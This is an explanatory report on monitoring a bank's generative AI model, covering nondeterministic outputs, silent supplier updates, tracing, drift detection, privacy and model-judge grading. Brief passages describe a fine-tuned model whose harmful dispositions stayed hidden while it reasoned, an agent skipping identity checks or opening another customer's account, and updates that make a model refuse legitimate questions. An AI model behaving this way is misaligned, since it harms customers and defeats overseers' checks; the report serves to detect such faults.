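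Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, shows that in practice a language model can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature zero. Researchers at the AI company sent a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

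The cause is rounding combined with batching. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A language model performs many additions for each token, and the server processes several customers' requests together in a batch. The fastest order for the additions depends on the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is. The man's question about his lost card might share a batch with 31 others at noon and run alone at midnight. The token scores then differ very slightly, which can change which of two almost tied tokens scores higher. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the seed doesn't prevent this, because the seed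 controls only the random draw.

The size of the effect depends on how many digits the computer keeps. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small Qwen model's top choice at 32,640 steps when it ran alone and in a batch of 32. No choices changed with 32-bit numbers, 45 changed with a 16-bit format, and 320, or about one in a hundred, changed with bfloat16, a coarser 16-bit format. One model happened to give identical results at every batch size they tried when the text was 512 tokens long, but not when it was 384. Testing at only one length could therefore easily convince an engineer that a system is deterministic when it isn't.

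One changed token can change the rest of an answer, especially when the model writes out long reasoning first. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran the same prompts at temperature zero on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. For one DeepSeek reasoning model, the standard deviation of accuracy on a maths competition across these combinations was 9 percentage points in bfloat16 and zero with 32-bit numbers. The competition has only 30 questions, so each one is worth more than three percentage points. On a set of 500 maths problems, the same model's standard deviation was about one point.

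An operator that runs its own servers can keep the additions in the same order every time. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but in a separate speed test, the fixed order increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42. A bank that rents its model is limited to what the supplier offers.

This randomness has little effect on averages. With 100,000 conversations a day, a steady error rate of 1 per cent will hardly vary by chance from one day to the next. But the randomness does make individual complaints harder to investigate. If the assistant gives the wrong fee once in a hundred runs of a prompt, an employee who replays it 50 times has about a 60 per cent chance of never seeing the error. Batching may also account for some of the flips that Thakur and colleagues attributed to wording, because they collected only one answer per wording, at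 temperature zero.

### A correct answer will eventually arrive

The bank learns within twelve months whether the woman repaid her car loan, but for most of the assistant's conversations it never learns whether the answer was correct. If a customer asks whether to pay off a credit card or build up savings first, several answers are defensible, and later events won't show which was correct.

Even when a question has a correct answer, that answer can change without any sign in the conversations. Suppose the bank raises the fee for a replacement card from 10 to 12 dollars and forgets to update its help page. Customers ask about the fee as before, and the assistant still answers 10 dollars, which is now wrong. This is concept drift, and as with the scorecard, comparing inputs and outputs with last month's can't reveal it.

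Whether ground truth is missing depends more on the task than on the technology. If the bank used a language model to sort complaints by product, an employee could confirm each label. Even with the scorecard, the bank never sees outcomes for the applicants it turns away. But people use generative models for much open-ended conversation, which researchers have measured less well. Thakur and colleagues used only benchmarks with answer keys, and they acknowledge that they don't know whether open-ended tasks show the same effects.

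### The model changes only when its owner retrains it

The bank's analysts decide when the scorecard's weights change, but a supplier can replace a rented model overnight and keep the same name. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists safety updates, cost savings and infrastructure changes as reasons for such replacements, and says that suppliers often don't announce them.

The best-known evidence is from 2023. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same tasks to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These are some of their results for GPT-4:

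| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime from composite numbers: correct | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Writing code: passed the tests exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Writing code: passed after removal of extra text | 52% | 70% |
| Survey questions on opinions: gave an opinion | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Questions that need several facts: matched the correct answer | 1.2% | 37.8% |

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the first version of the paper did not show that GPT-4 had become less capable, although many readers took it as proof. Every number in the original maths test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would get full marks. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". In their view, neither version was checking for divisors,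 and a change in the default guess looked like a collapse in ability.

Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, and the figures in the table come from that revision. The March version still did much better than the June one. The two teams' results probably disagree because they tested different numbers. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random, so more than half should have been even and easy to rule out as primes, while Narayanan and Kapoor removed every number with a factor below 30.

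They argued more broadly that a model's capability differs from its behaviour. Suppliers rarely repeat the training from scratch that gives a model most of its capabilities, but they regularly fine-tune it, meaning they train it further on a smaller set of examples, and this can change what it does with a given prompt. The coding results fit this account well. The June version put formatting marks around its code, which made the programs fail when the researchers submitted them unedited. With the marks removed, more programs passed than in March.

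Narayanan and Kapoor didn't consider the change harmless, though. Software that relies on a particular behaviour can break when that behaviour changes, even if the model could still do the task with a different prompt. The bank's main concern is the behaviour, because that is what its customers get.

Chen and colleagues also checked how much of the difference was random. They ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on the opinion questions, and 2.8 per cent of the March version's answers and 7.0 per cent of the June version's answers changed between runs. By comparison, 27 per cent of answers changed between the two versions. But the study compared dated versions that OpenAI offered side by side, so it doesn't show a supplier changing a model unannounced.

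*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) looked for unannounced changes at 189 endpoints, the addresses through which customers' software reaches a hosted model. It queried them every hour for more than four months, tracked the probabilities behind a single token, and identified 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Of the 37, 34 affected open-weight models. Downloading such a model protects the bank from surprise changes, but renting it from a hosting company does not. Two of the companies declined to give details when asked about the changes, though one said it made changes regularly.

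These numbers don't measure how often customers would notice a difference, because a small shift in probabilities may leave the answers just as good. The method also works only where the supplier reveals the probabilities. Many suppliers don't, so the sample may not represent the market.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), which examines how chatbots respond to users with delusional beliefs, reports a bigger change in behaviour. In August 2025, ChatGPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive when tested through OpenAI's API. By October the ratio had reversed. Different teams ran the two tests, so a difference in set-up could be partly responsible. But the results for the older ChatGPT-4o barely changed between the same tests, so a change in ChatGPT-5 is the more likely explanation.

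The bank itself can also change the assistant's behaviour by editing the system prompt or a setting, without changing the model's weights. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model's answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. An operator that turns off reasoning to save money could expose a fault that earlier tests had missed. Kaplan induced the fault deliberately and found this pattern in one small model, so it's unclear how common it is in commercial services.

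### Each model has one task

The scorecard only predicts default, so one calibration check covers everything it does. The assistant explains fees, freezes cards, describes mortgages and calms people waiting for a refund. *Observability for Generative AI* (2025), a blog post by a developer of a commercial monitoring tool, argues that teams therefore need to find out which of a model's tasks is failing.

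Suppose 2 per cent of the conversations are about mortgages, the largest loans most customers will ever take out, and the share of these that the assistant answers correctly falls from 95 to 60 per cent. About 700 more customers a day would get a wrong answer, but the overall score would drop by only 0.7 percentage points, which could easily pass for noise in a small sample.

Kaplan ran into this problem in a preliminary experiment, where an overall score across seven kinds of behaviour didn't change after harmful fine-tuning, although two of the seven clearly did. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 got worse at one task and better at another between the same two versions, and an average would have hidden both changes. The bank can break down the assistant's results by topic, much as it breaks down the scorecard's errors by region, but it has to discover the topics first, and customers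 can bring up new ones at any time.

### Why retraining is rarely the first remedy

When the scorecard's predictions go wrong and the data feed is sound, the bank adjusts or retrains the scorecard. The bank doesn't own the assistant's weights, and the fault may lie outside the model. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists the prompts, the model, the retrieval system, the tools, user feedback and the policy on refusals as places where drift can occur. Retraining addresses only some of these. For example, if the help page shows an old fee, a better model will repeat that fee more reliably.

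Retraining can also cause new problems in a language model that the bank tunes itself. Kaplan cites research showing that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. Retraining makes sense for a persistent fault in the model, such as confusion over the bank's product names. Otherwise, the bank has quicker options:

| Remedy | When the bank might use it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
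| Edit the system prompt | The assistant keeps recommending other banks' cards | The new wording can alter answers on unrelated subjects |
| Change the retrieved content | A help page lists an old fee | Other pages may still contain the same error |
| Pin or switch the model version | Answers got worse after the supplier's update | Suppliers eventually withdraw old versions |
| Add a filter | Answers contain fees that aren't on the price list | The filter may block correct answers too |
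| Roll back to an earlier configuration | Complaints rose after yesterday's release | The bank loses any improvements in that release |

Pinning means requesting a dated version of a model instead of whichever version currently has its general name. In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor complained that OpenAI kept such versions for only a few months. Pinning also depends on the supplier keeping everything else unchanged, including the number format and the serving software. Xie adds human review and suspending a feature as further responses to an alarm. The bank could, for instance, stop the assistant from freezing cards and send those requests to its staff.

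### What carries over

Many classical methods still work once the bank has a number to track. Xie proposes scoring each interaction and applying the usual change-detection methods to the scores. The bank could check a daily sample of fee answers against its price list and plot the error rate on a CUSUM chart. It would need to recalculate the alarm limits, because false-alarm rates like those for the scorecard's chart are calculated for independent measurements. Measurements aren't independent when customers follow up on one another's complaints or rephrase a question after a bad answer.

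Generative systems also still need baselines, but Kaplan recommends first comparing two samples from the same unchanged model to see how large a difference chance alone produces. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a system that sends a fixed set of prompts to an endpoint and accumulates evidence of a change. Its statistical method lets the operator check the results at any time, whereas doing so with an ordinary significance test would raise the false-alarm rate.

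For generative models, data checks apply to the parts of the prompt instead of input fields. Software can check that the fee table isn't blank, the retrieved pages are current and the customer's message hasn't been cut off.

Some conversations do have outcomes that the bank can check. The courier's records would show that the man's replacement card took six days to arrive, not the three the assistant had promised. The bank can compare every delivery promise with the actual delivery, just as it compares predicted and actual defaults. This works for promises and transactions, but not for advice about savings.

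Independent review also applies to generative models. Someone who didn't build the assistant should examine its tests, its limits and the reasons for using it, as a validator does for the scorecard. The reviewer needs a record of the exact model, prompt and settings that produced the results. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that after an unannounced change, compliance documents may describe a different model from the one customers are using.

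## Which signals should be recorded from a generative system?

When a customer complains about the scorecard, staff can look up the model version, the input fields and the probability. To investigate a complaint about the assistant, they need a trace, which is the linked record of every step the system took to answer one request.

### A disputed payment

On 20 May a customer writes that she doesn't recognise a 64-dollar card payment from 2 March, and asks whether she can dispute it. The assistant tells her she is too late, because the bank accepts disputes only within 60 days. In fact the bank raised the limit to 120 days last year, and only 79 days have passed. This is the trace:

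| Step | What the bank records | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| User message | Text, language, conversation number | – |
| Input filter | Allowed, under version 12 of the filter policy | 0.1 |
| Retrieval | Search text; help page 118 (relevance score 0.91), help page 40 (0.62) | 0.2 |
| First model call | System prompt version 41; model requested and model returned; temperature 0.2; 2,900 tokens in, 40 out; stopped to call a tool | 0.9 |
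| Tool call | Payment search by account, amount and date; one match | 0.3 |
| Second model call | Same prompt version, model and settings; 3,600 tokens in, 140 out; ended normally | 2.1 |
| Output filter | Allowed | 0.2 |
| Answer | Text of the reply | 3.8 in total |
| User reaction | No rating; asked again after 40 seconds, then asked for an employee | – |

None of these steps failed. Both filters allowed the text, and the customer had her answer in under four seconds. The help page number is the useful clue, because an employee who opens page 118 will find the old page on disputes, which someone forgot to remove when the bank published the new one. Without that number, the employee would see only a wrong answer and might blame the model.

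### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines standard ways to record what software does. A span records one step and has a start time, an end time and named fields. A trace links the spans together. Standard names let a bank switch suppliers without rebuilding all its charts.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines fields for most of the items in the table, including the temperature, the token counts and the reason the model stopped. It also defines an identifier and a relevance score for retrieved documents. There are separate fields for the requested model and the model that answered, so the bank can see when a general model name starts to point to a new dated version, but not when the supplier changes a model without changing its name.

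OpenTelemetry's list of operations includes model calls, retrieval and tool use, but not filter decisions. One of Microsoft's software libraries adds its own span for filter decisions, with fields for what the filter checked, what it decided and under which policy. The bank can likewise add a field for the version number of its system prompt.

The OpenTelemetry GenAI conventions are unfinished. The project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release by 21 August (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*). Everything in the repository still had the status "Development" on 4 December (Holloran, 2026, *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*), so field names can still change.

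Suppliers are adding support for OpenTelemetry anyway. Smith's *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (2026) reports that Anthropic introduced trace export for its Claude Platform as a public beta in October 2026. Connecting a new software framework still takes substantial engineering time, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). The OpenTelemetry project has been testing whether AI agents can do much of that work, with engineers reviewing the results.

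Figures recorded under the same standard name may not be comparable across suppliers. Suppliers store the processed form of recurring text, such as a system prompt, and charge less when they reuse it. Holloran found that OpenAI's count of input tokens includes this cached text, while Anthropic's excludes it. If 3,000 of the 3,600 tokens in the second model call came from the cache, OpenAI would report 3,600 input tokens and Anthropic 600. A chart that copied both figures would make Anthropic's model appear to use one-sixth as many input tokens for the same call.

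Retries cause a similar problem. Suppose the supplier is overloaded and rejects the first request, but the software's second attempt succeeds. If the span covers only the second attempt, the trace shows one fast call, although the customer waited for both attempts.

### Signals by layer

Staff cannot read 100,000 traces a day, so the bank needs totals and averages as well as individual traces. The table groups the main ones by the five layers that Naveed and colleagues use.

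| Layer | Signal | Fault it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | Age of help pages; blank or cut-off text | Staff forgot to update a page | Errors in a recent page |
| Preprocessing | Topics and languages of messages | Customers have started asking about something new | A changed answer to an old question |
| Inference | Relevance of retrieved pages | The search didn't find the right page | A model that ignores the right page |
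| Inference | Refusal rate | An update made the model too cautious | Whether each refusal was justified |
| Inference | Output length and reason for stopping | Answers break off in the middle | Wrong answers of normal length |
| Agent steps | Tool calls, their arguments and their order | The assistant repeats a call or skips an identity check | A valid call that the customer didn't want |
| Serving infrastructure | Waiting time, time-outs, retries | The supplier is overloaded | Fast answers that are wrong |
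| Serving infrastructure | Tokens and cost per conversation | A loop, or a prompt that has grown too long | Whether the answer was worth the cost |
| Application and business | Repeated questions, requests for an employee | Answers don't solve the problem | Customers who believe a wrong answer |
| Application and business | Complaints, reversed transactions | Harm that has already happened | Customers who never complain |

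Holloran recommends recording the delay until the first part of the answer appears, because that is the delay users feel. An answer that starts after one second and takes six to finish can seem faster than one that appears all at once after four.

Much of the advice about generative signals comes from vendors of monitoring tools. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, all coverage of retrieval quality and agents' task execution came from outside the academic literature, mostly from tool websites and preprints. Serving infrastructure received less attention than any other layer. Only five of the 60 tools listed in the review cover as many as four layers.

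### Counterparts of the classical signals

| Classical signal | Nearest generative counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or out-of-range fields | Blank pages, cut-off messages | Free text has no valid range |
| Drift in an input field | Drift in topics, languages or descriptions of messages | Somebody has to define the categories |
| Prediction drift | Changes in refusal rate, output length or choice of tools | A wrong answer can leave all three unchanged |
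| Predicted probability | Token probabilities, if the supplier reveals them | They apply to the wording, and a likely sentence can be false |
| Calibration against outcomes | None for most conversations | The bank can check only promises and transactions |
| AUROC | None for open-ended answers | The assistant doesn't rank customers by risk |
| Early arrears | Repeated questions and later phone calls | They appear within minutes or days |
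| Change in which fields drive predictions | None that is equally direct | Page numbers show what the model received, not what it relied on |
| Error rate by region or customer group | Error rate by topic or language | The bank has to sort the conversations first |
| Response time and availability | The same, plus time until the answer begins | Waiting time also depends on the length of the answer |

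### Retrieval quality and answer quality

The assistant's answer about the 60-day limit matched the page it received, so the answer would have scored full marks on a faithfulness check, which tests whether answers follow their sources. The fault was in the retrieval, and a better language model wouldn't have fixed it. Naveed and colleagues therefore recommend measuring retrieval and generation separately.

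Two standard measures of retrieval are precision, the share of retrieved passages that are relevant, and recall, the share of all relevant passages that the search retrieved. If the search returns five passages, two of them relevant, and the help pages contain four relevant passages in total, precision is 0.4 and recall is 0.5. The bank can estimate precision on live traffic by having someone read a sample. Recall is harder to estimate, because that person would have to know about every relevant passage, including those the search missed. The relevance score in the trace can't replace these measures. Page 118 scored 0.91 because it was about disputed payments, and the score didn't depend on whether the page was current.

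A correct answer can also hide bad retrieval. If the search returns nothing useful, the model may still give the right limit from its training data, but that answer will be wrong once the bank changes the limit.

### Refusals and length

The refusal rate is the share of requests that the assistant declines. If it rises from 3 to 6 per cent after a supplier's update, the new version may be turning away legitimate questions, or more fraudsters may be asking about other people's accounts, in which case the refusals are correct. Breaking the rate down by topic helps to distinguish these causes, since an increase confined to mortgage questions is unlikely to be fraud. A falling rate also needs attention because attackers may have found a way past the rules.

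Counting refusals would have caught the sharp fall in how often GPT-4 gave an opinion, which Chen and colleagues measured in 2023. However, a search for phrases such as "I can't help with that" will miss a reply that politely sends the customer to a branch. The bank should also count blocked answers separately, because an overactive filter and an overcautious model need different remedies.

Output length is very easy to measure, and it can reveal that a new model version writes twice as much or that a token limit is cutting answers off. But the average can hide faults. If one answer in twenty comes back empty and the others grow by 5 per cent, the average barely changes, but a count of very short answers would show the fault immediately. Length won't help detect wrong fees, because "10 dollars" is as long as "12 dollars".

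### What customers do next

Repeated questions are a good sign that an answer was unclear or didn't seem right, as when the woman with the disputed payment asked again after 40 seconds. But they don't reliably show whether the answer was correct. The man who extended his hotel booking to wait for his card believed the answer he got, so he had no reason to ask again.

Abandonment is harder to interpret. A customer who stops writing may have what she needs or may have given up. To help tell which, the bank can link the conversation to later events, such as a phone call about the same subject within a day. Edits are more informative, but they exist only where someone reuses the text. If employees used the assistant to draft letters, the bank could measure how much of each draft they changed. Heavy editing might indicate factual errors or just a dislike of the tone, and an employee in a hurry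 may send an incorrect draft unchanged.

Escalation, the transfer of a conversation to an employee, can be a failure or the right outcome. For example, the bank may want every dispute of more than 1,000 dollars to go to a person. If managers reward only a low escalation rate, the easiest way to achieve it is to make the button for reaching an employee harder to find. The bank should therefore count both the transfers that the assistant could have avoided and the cases it should have transferred but didn't.

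### Thumbs-up ratings

Most customers never rate an answer, and those who do aren't typical. Suppose 90,000 of the day's 100,000 customers are satisfied and 1 per cent of them leave a rating, while 5 per cent of the 10,000 dissatisfied customers do. The bank receives 900 thumbs-up and 500 thumbs-down, which is 64 per cent approval, when the true figure is 90 per cent.

The bank could still follow the trend if the bias were constant, but the bias can change. If a new design doubles the share of satisfied customers who leave a rating, approval rises to 78 per cent even though the answers are no better.

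Ratings also measure satisfaction rather than accuracy. A user may give a thumbs-down after being correctly told that a payment isn't refundable, or a thumbs-up to a wrong answer they wanted to hear.

*Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) analyses ratings of two features in Microsoft's productivity software. It reports that 27 per cent of 5,293 rated requests to create documents got a thumbs-up, compared with 70.5 per cent of 2,346 rated questions about Excel files. (An earlier passage swaps these two shares.) Different people may choose to rate each feature, so the gap doesn't prove that the Excel feature works better. Comparing a feature's ratings with its own past ratings is safer, after checking that the share of users who leave ratings hasn't changed.

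### When an agent's steps are wrong

Suppose an employee corrects the deadline, and the customer then asks the assistant to open the dispute. The assistant replies, correctly, that it has opened a dispute for the 64-dollar payment. The trace might still show that it first opened another customer's account, skipped the identity check, or opened the same dispute twice. Naveed and colleagues give similar examples of problems that may not be visible in a final response, including loops, invalid arguments and a correct answer reached through an unsafe action.

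Ordinary tracing wasn't designed for this. It has spans for web requests and database queries but none for calling an agent, as Greptime (2026) explains, so the generative conventions add new types. With these in place, the bank can measure the steps directly:

- the share of tool calls with valid arguments, such as an account that belongs to the customer in the conversation
- the number of steps per completed task, and how often the assistant makes the same call twice
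- the share of conversations in which required steps happened in the right order, such as an identity check before any account search
- whether the bank's own records match the request, in this case exactly one open dispute for the right payment

The last of these is the most reliable, because it doesn't depend on anything the model wrote. It wouldn't reveal that the assistant had looked at someone else's account while doing the task, so the bank needs the check on arguments as well. There is often more than one sensible way to do a task, so comparing every trace with one ideal sequence of steps would raise an alarm for each harmless variation.

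### Drift in text

Customers' messages have no fixed fields, but the bank can turn them into numbers in several ways. One is an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that similar texts get similar lists. The bank can average the embeddings of this week's messages and measure the distance from last month's average. This requires no categories, but nobody can tell from a distance of 0.08 what has changed. If the messages of two groups of customers shift in opposite directions, the average may not move. A new version of the embedding model changes all the numbers, so the bank then has to recalculate its baseline.

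Topic clusters are easier to interpret. Software groups similar embeddings, someone names the groups, and the bank tracks the share of messages in each. It can then compare the shares using the population stability index (PSI), which has the same weakness here as before. Suppose disputes double from 4 to 8 per cent of messages, or from 4,000 to 8,000 a day, and the other topics shrink in proportion. The PSI is only 0.03, far below the usual threshold of 0.1. Another problem is that fixed clusters put messages on a new subject into the closest existing group. Regrouping the messages solves this but makes it hard to compare the new shares with the old ones.

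The bank can also have a language model fill in a form about each message, which turns free text back into fields. ProxyDrift, which Levit and colleagues built at Microsoft, uses a form that has 21 fields and does not include the message itself. A language model fills in 17 of the fields, such as the user's intention, tone and subject, and ordinary software measures the other four, such as the number of words.

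ProxyDrift compares live traffic with the test set that engineers use to evaluate the product. For each field it calculates the Jensen–Shannon distance d between the two distributions, and then a score:

alignment = max(0, 1 − d / average d after random shuffling)

Shuffling reassigns the test set's shares to categories at random. An alignment score of 1 means the two distributions are identical, and 0 means the test set is no closer to live traffic than chance would make it. Suppose 80 per cent of the bank's messages are about cards and 20 per cent about loans, while its test questions are split 60 to 40. The distance is 0.187. With the test shares swapped it is 0.353, so the average over both arrangements is 0.270 and the alignment score is 1 − 0.187/0.270 = 0.31. ProxyDrift labels any score below one-third "bad". The overall score is a weighted average of the fields' scores. Experts set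 the weights, and fields that largely repeat each other count for less.

The monitored software has hundreds of millions of users. For one experiment, Levit and colleagues took a week of requests to create Excel files (2 to 8 April 2026). The test set that engineers had assembled by hand scored 0.284. A synthetic set of about 1,000 descriptions scored 0.917 when the researchers preserved the relations between fields, and 0.897 when they drew each field independently.

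The synthetic sets score high partly because the researchers drew them from the same distributions that the score compares. The old test set's low score is more interesting. A model judge, a language model instructed to grade outputs, also rated the product's accuracy lower on the matched set, at 3.71 out of 5 compared with 4.29 on the old set. Levit and colleagues conclude that the old set had made the product look better than it was. That is plausible, although artificial requests could also be harder for reasons unrelated to real use.

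The fields were poor predictors of whether users were happy. Seven had a stable relationship with the ratings, but even the strongest removed less than 3 per cent of the uncertainty about whether a user would give a thumbs-up. Of the rated requests that expressed frustration, 93 per cent got a thumbs-down, but so did 73 per cent of all rated requests.

ProxyDrift helped engineers find one fault. Questions about formulas, filters, charts and cell styling in Excel files got more thumbs-down ratings than average, though none of the four differences was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The engineers discovered that the software was dropping some information about these features to save space before the model received the file. They restored much of it and retested a small sample of 20 answers that had received a thumbs-down, five for each type of question. Eight became satisfactory.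 None of the experiments measured how quickly ProxyDrift detects a change in live traffic.

These methods can't detect concept drift, such as a new fee that customers ask about in the same words as before. It was also the least monitored property in the review by Naveed and colleagues, covered by only two of 94 sources.

### Privacy

The most useful traces are also the most intrusive. A disputed payment may reveal that a customer visited a clinic or stayed at a hotel. People type in card numbers, mention a divorce or explain why they can't pay their rent, and the conversation number links these details together. The scorecard's records are sensitive too, but the bank chose those fields in advance, whereas it can't control what a customer types.

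For this reason, the OpenTelemetry conventions leave out the text of prompts and answers unless an operator turns it on. Holloran adds that the company hosting a bank's traces probably has looser access controls than the bank's own database. A trace without text still contains the prompt version, the model, the page numbers and the waiting times. In the disputed-payment case, the number of the help page would have been enough to find the fault, though not if the model had misread the correct page.

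Redaction removes identifying details before storage. Software can easily recognise a 16-digit card number and replace it with a placeholder, but it is much less likely to recognise that "the only dentist in our village" identifies someone. Too much redaction destroys evidence. If every amount is removed from a log, reviewers can't tell from it that the assistant gave the wrong fee.

The bank also has to decide how long to keep the text. It could delete most conversations after 30 days and keep the rest of the trace for two years. If the woman with the disputed payment complained in August, staff would still know which help page the assistant had used in May, but not what it had told her. The bank could keep conversations longer if they led to a complaint or a transfer to an employee. It would also need to keep a small random sample, because it can't estimate from complaints how often the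 assistant gets things right.

Aggregate analysis lets staff study conversations without reading them. Inside Microsoft's protected environment, ProxyDrift's language model uses the text to fill in forms with 21 fields, and only the completed forms leave that environment. An unusual combination of answers could still point to one person, particularly in a small organisation.

Levit and colleagues describe Anthropic's Clio as a system that uses an AI assistant to group millions of conversations with Claude. A model first summarises each conversation, and software groups similar summaries. The model then writes a title and description for each group, with instructions to leave out private details, and analysts see only groups above a minimum size. Because Clio doesn't use a fixed form, it can find subjects that nobody thought to include in one, but its groups are harder to compare from month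 to month than ProxyDrift's fixed fields.

When Anthropic introduced Clio in 2024, it acknowledged that some private information might still get through. It also said that it didn't use Clio's results for automatic action against users, because of the risk of false positives. The minimum group size can also hide problems that affect few users. If the bank used a similar method with a minimum of 100 conversations, a wrong answer that reached 20 customers would never appear as a separate group, and staff would need the individual traces to find it.

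## How can live outputs be scored when there is no correct answer on file?

A trace records what the assistant did, but someone still has to decide whether the answer was good. At 100,000 conversations a day, the bank can grade only a sample. It writes a grading rule and divides the work among ordinary software, a model judge and its own staff. The model judge makes mistakes, so the bank also has to measure the judge's error rate and correct for it.

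### Choosing the conversations

Suppose the bank draws 1,000 conversations a day at random and picks another 300 that look suspicious, for example because the customer asked the same question twice. Reviewers find more faults per hour in the suspicious conversations, but the bank has to exclude them when it calculates the failure rate. If 2 per cent of the random conversations fail and 15 per cent of the suspicious ones do, pooling them gives 65 failures in 1,300, or 5 per cent, which is two and a half times the true rate.

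Rare topics need extra graded conversations. Only about 20 of the 1,000 random conversations concern mortgages, so the bank might grade 200 mortgage conversations and give each a tenth of the usual weight in the overall rate. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated a mild loss of quality confined to one topic. A monitor that tracked each topic separately detected the loss, but one that pooled all topics never did, however many answers it graded within the range tested.

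### A grading rule

"Was this a good answer?" leaves too much to the grader. A narrower rule could cover only whether the bank's documents support the answer. The grader gets the customer's question, the passages that the assistant retrieved, the answer, and these instructions:

1. List every factual claim about the bank's products, prices, limits, deadlines or procedures.
2. Mark a claim "supported" if a passage states it or if it follows from one by simple arithmetic. Otherwise mark it "unsupported". Do not rely on your own knowledge.
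3. Fail the answer if any claim is unsupported, and pass it if all are supported. If it makes no factual claims, write "not applicable".
4. Ignore length, tone and formatting.
5. Quote the passage behind each supported claim.

If the help page gives three to six days for delivery abroad, the answer "your card will arrive in three days" fails. The bank should count the "not applicable" answers separately, because an assistant that declined every question would never fail.

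This is a faithfulness check, so it can't catch an outdated page like the one behind the 60-day dispute limit.

### Code, judges and people

Software should do whatever grading it can, such as comparing quoted fees with the price list. A model judge may add little in such cases. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) compares the two methods on 10,890 answers that were numbers, dates, names or lists. The accuracy scores differed by no more than one percentage point for each type of answer.

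Free text has no standard form for software to match, so the bank sends it to the judge. Experts then grade some of the same conversations without seeing the judge's verdicts. The experts won't always agree. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two people who checked whether sources supported 49 claims reached the same verdict on 87.8 per cent of them. A disagreement between experts often means the rule needs clearer wording.

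### Agreement with experts

Suppose experts and the judge both grade 1,000 random conversations:

| | Judge flags a failure | Judge passes the answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts find a failure | 21 | 5 | 26 |
| Experts find no failure | 29 | 945 | 974 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the judge flags, here 21 out of 26, or about 0.80. Specificity is the share of sound answers that it passes, here 945 out of 974, or 0.97.

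The judge agrees with the experts on 96.6 per cent of conversations, which sounds excellent. However, a judge that passed everything would agree on 97.4 per cent. Cohen's kappa allows for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With these totals, chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.026 + 0.95 × 0.974 = 0.927, so kappa is about 0.53. Kappa is zero for the judge that passes everything.

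Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on about 541,000 judgments. On a common benchmark where judges pick the better of two answers, raw agreement with people ranged from 79 to 85 per cent, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged only from 0.38 to 0.51. That correction alone would reduce 85 per cent agreement to a kappa of 0.7 or more, so it can't explain the whole gap. The raw figure also leaves out pairs that people called ties, which probably accounts for much of the rest. Rankings changed with the task as well. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on this benchmark and nearly last on a harder one with objectively correct answers.

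Judges do well when the criteria are concrete. In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025), a GPT-4o judge graded 522 summaries of customer-service cases against three yes-or-no criteria. On almost every measure, it matched an expert auditor's labels better than ordinary human annotators did. The retail study reports a kappa of 0.96 between its judge and human graders, which it attributes to well-defined reference answers.

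Model judges do much worse on tasks with looser criteria. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with people's preferences in only 68 per cent of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbot answers. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes the case closest to the bank's, a document-based policy assistant for students. A GPT-5.4 judge and human raters scored its answers from 0 to 2. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.40 on whether answers followed the documents and 0.14 on whether they were correct. Comparing averages would have hidden the disagreement, since the average score for following the documents was 1.67 from the judge and 1.63 from people.

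A judge can also be good at catching wrong answers but reject too many right ones. In a test on legal questions in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), the judge caught 97 per cent of the wrong answers but also rejected 15 per cent of the right ones, some of them only for lacking detail. Most of its rejections were still correct, because 28 per cent of the answers were wrong. If 2 per cent of the bank's answers failed, a judge with the same error rates would flag about 17 per cent of conversations, and only one flag in eight or nine would be correct.

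### Order, length and formatting

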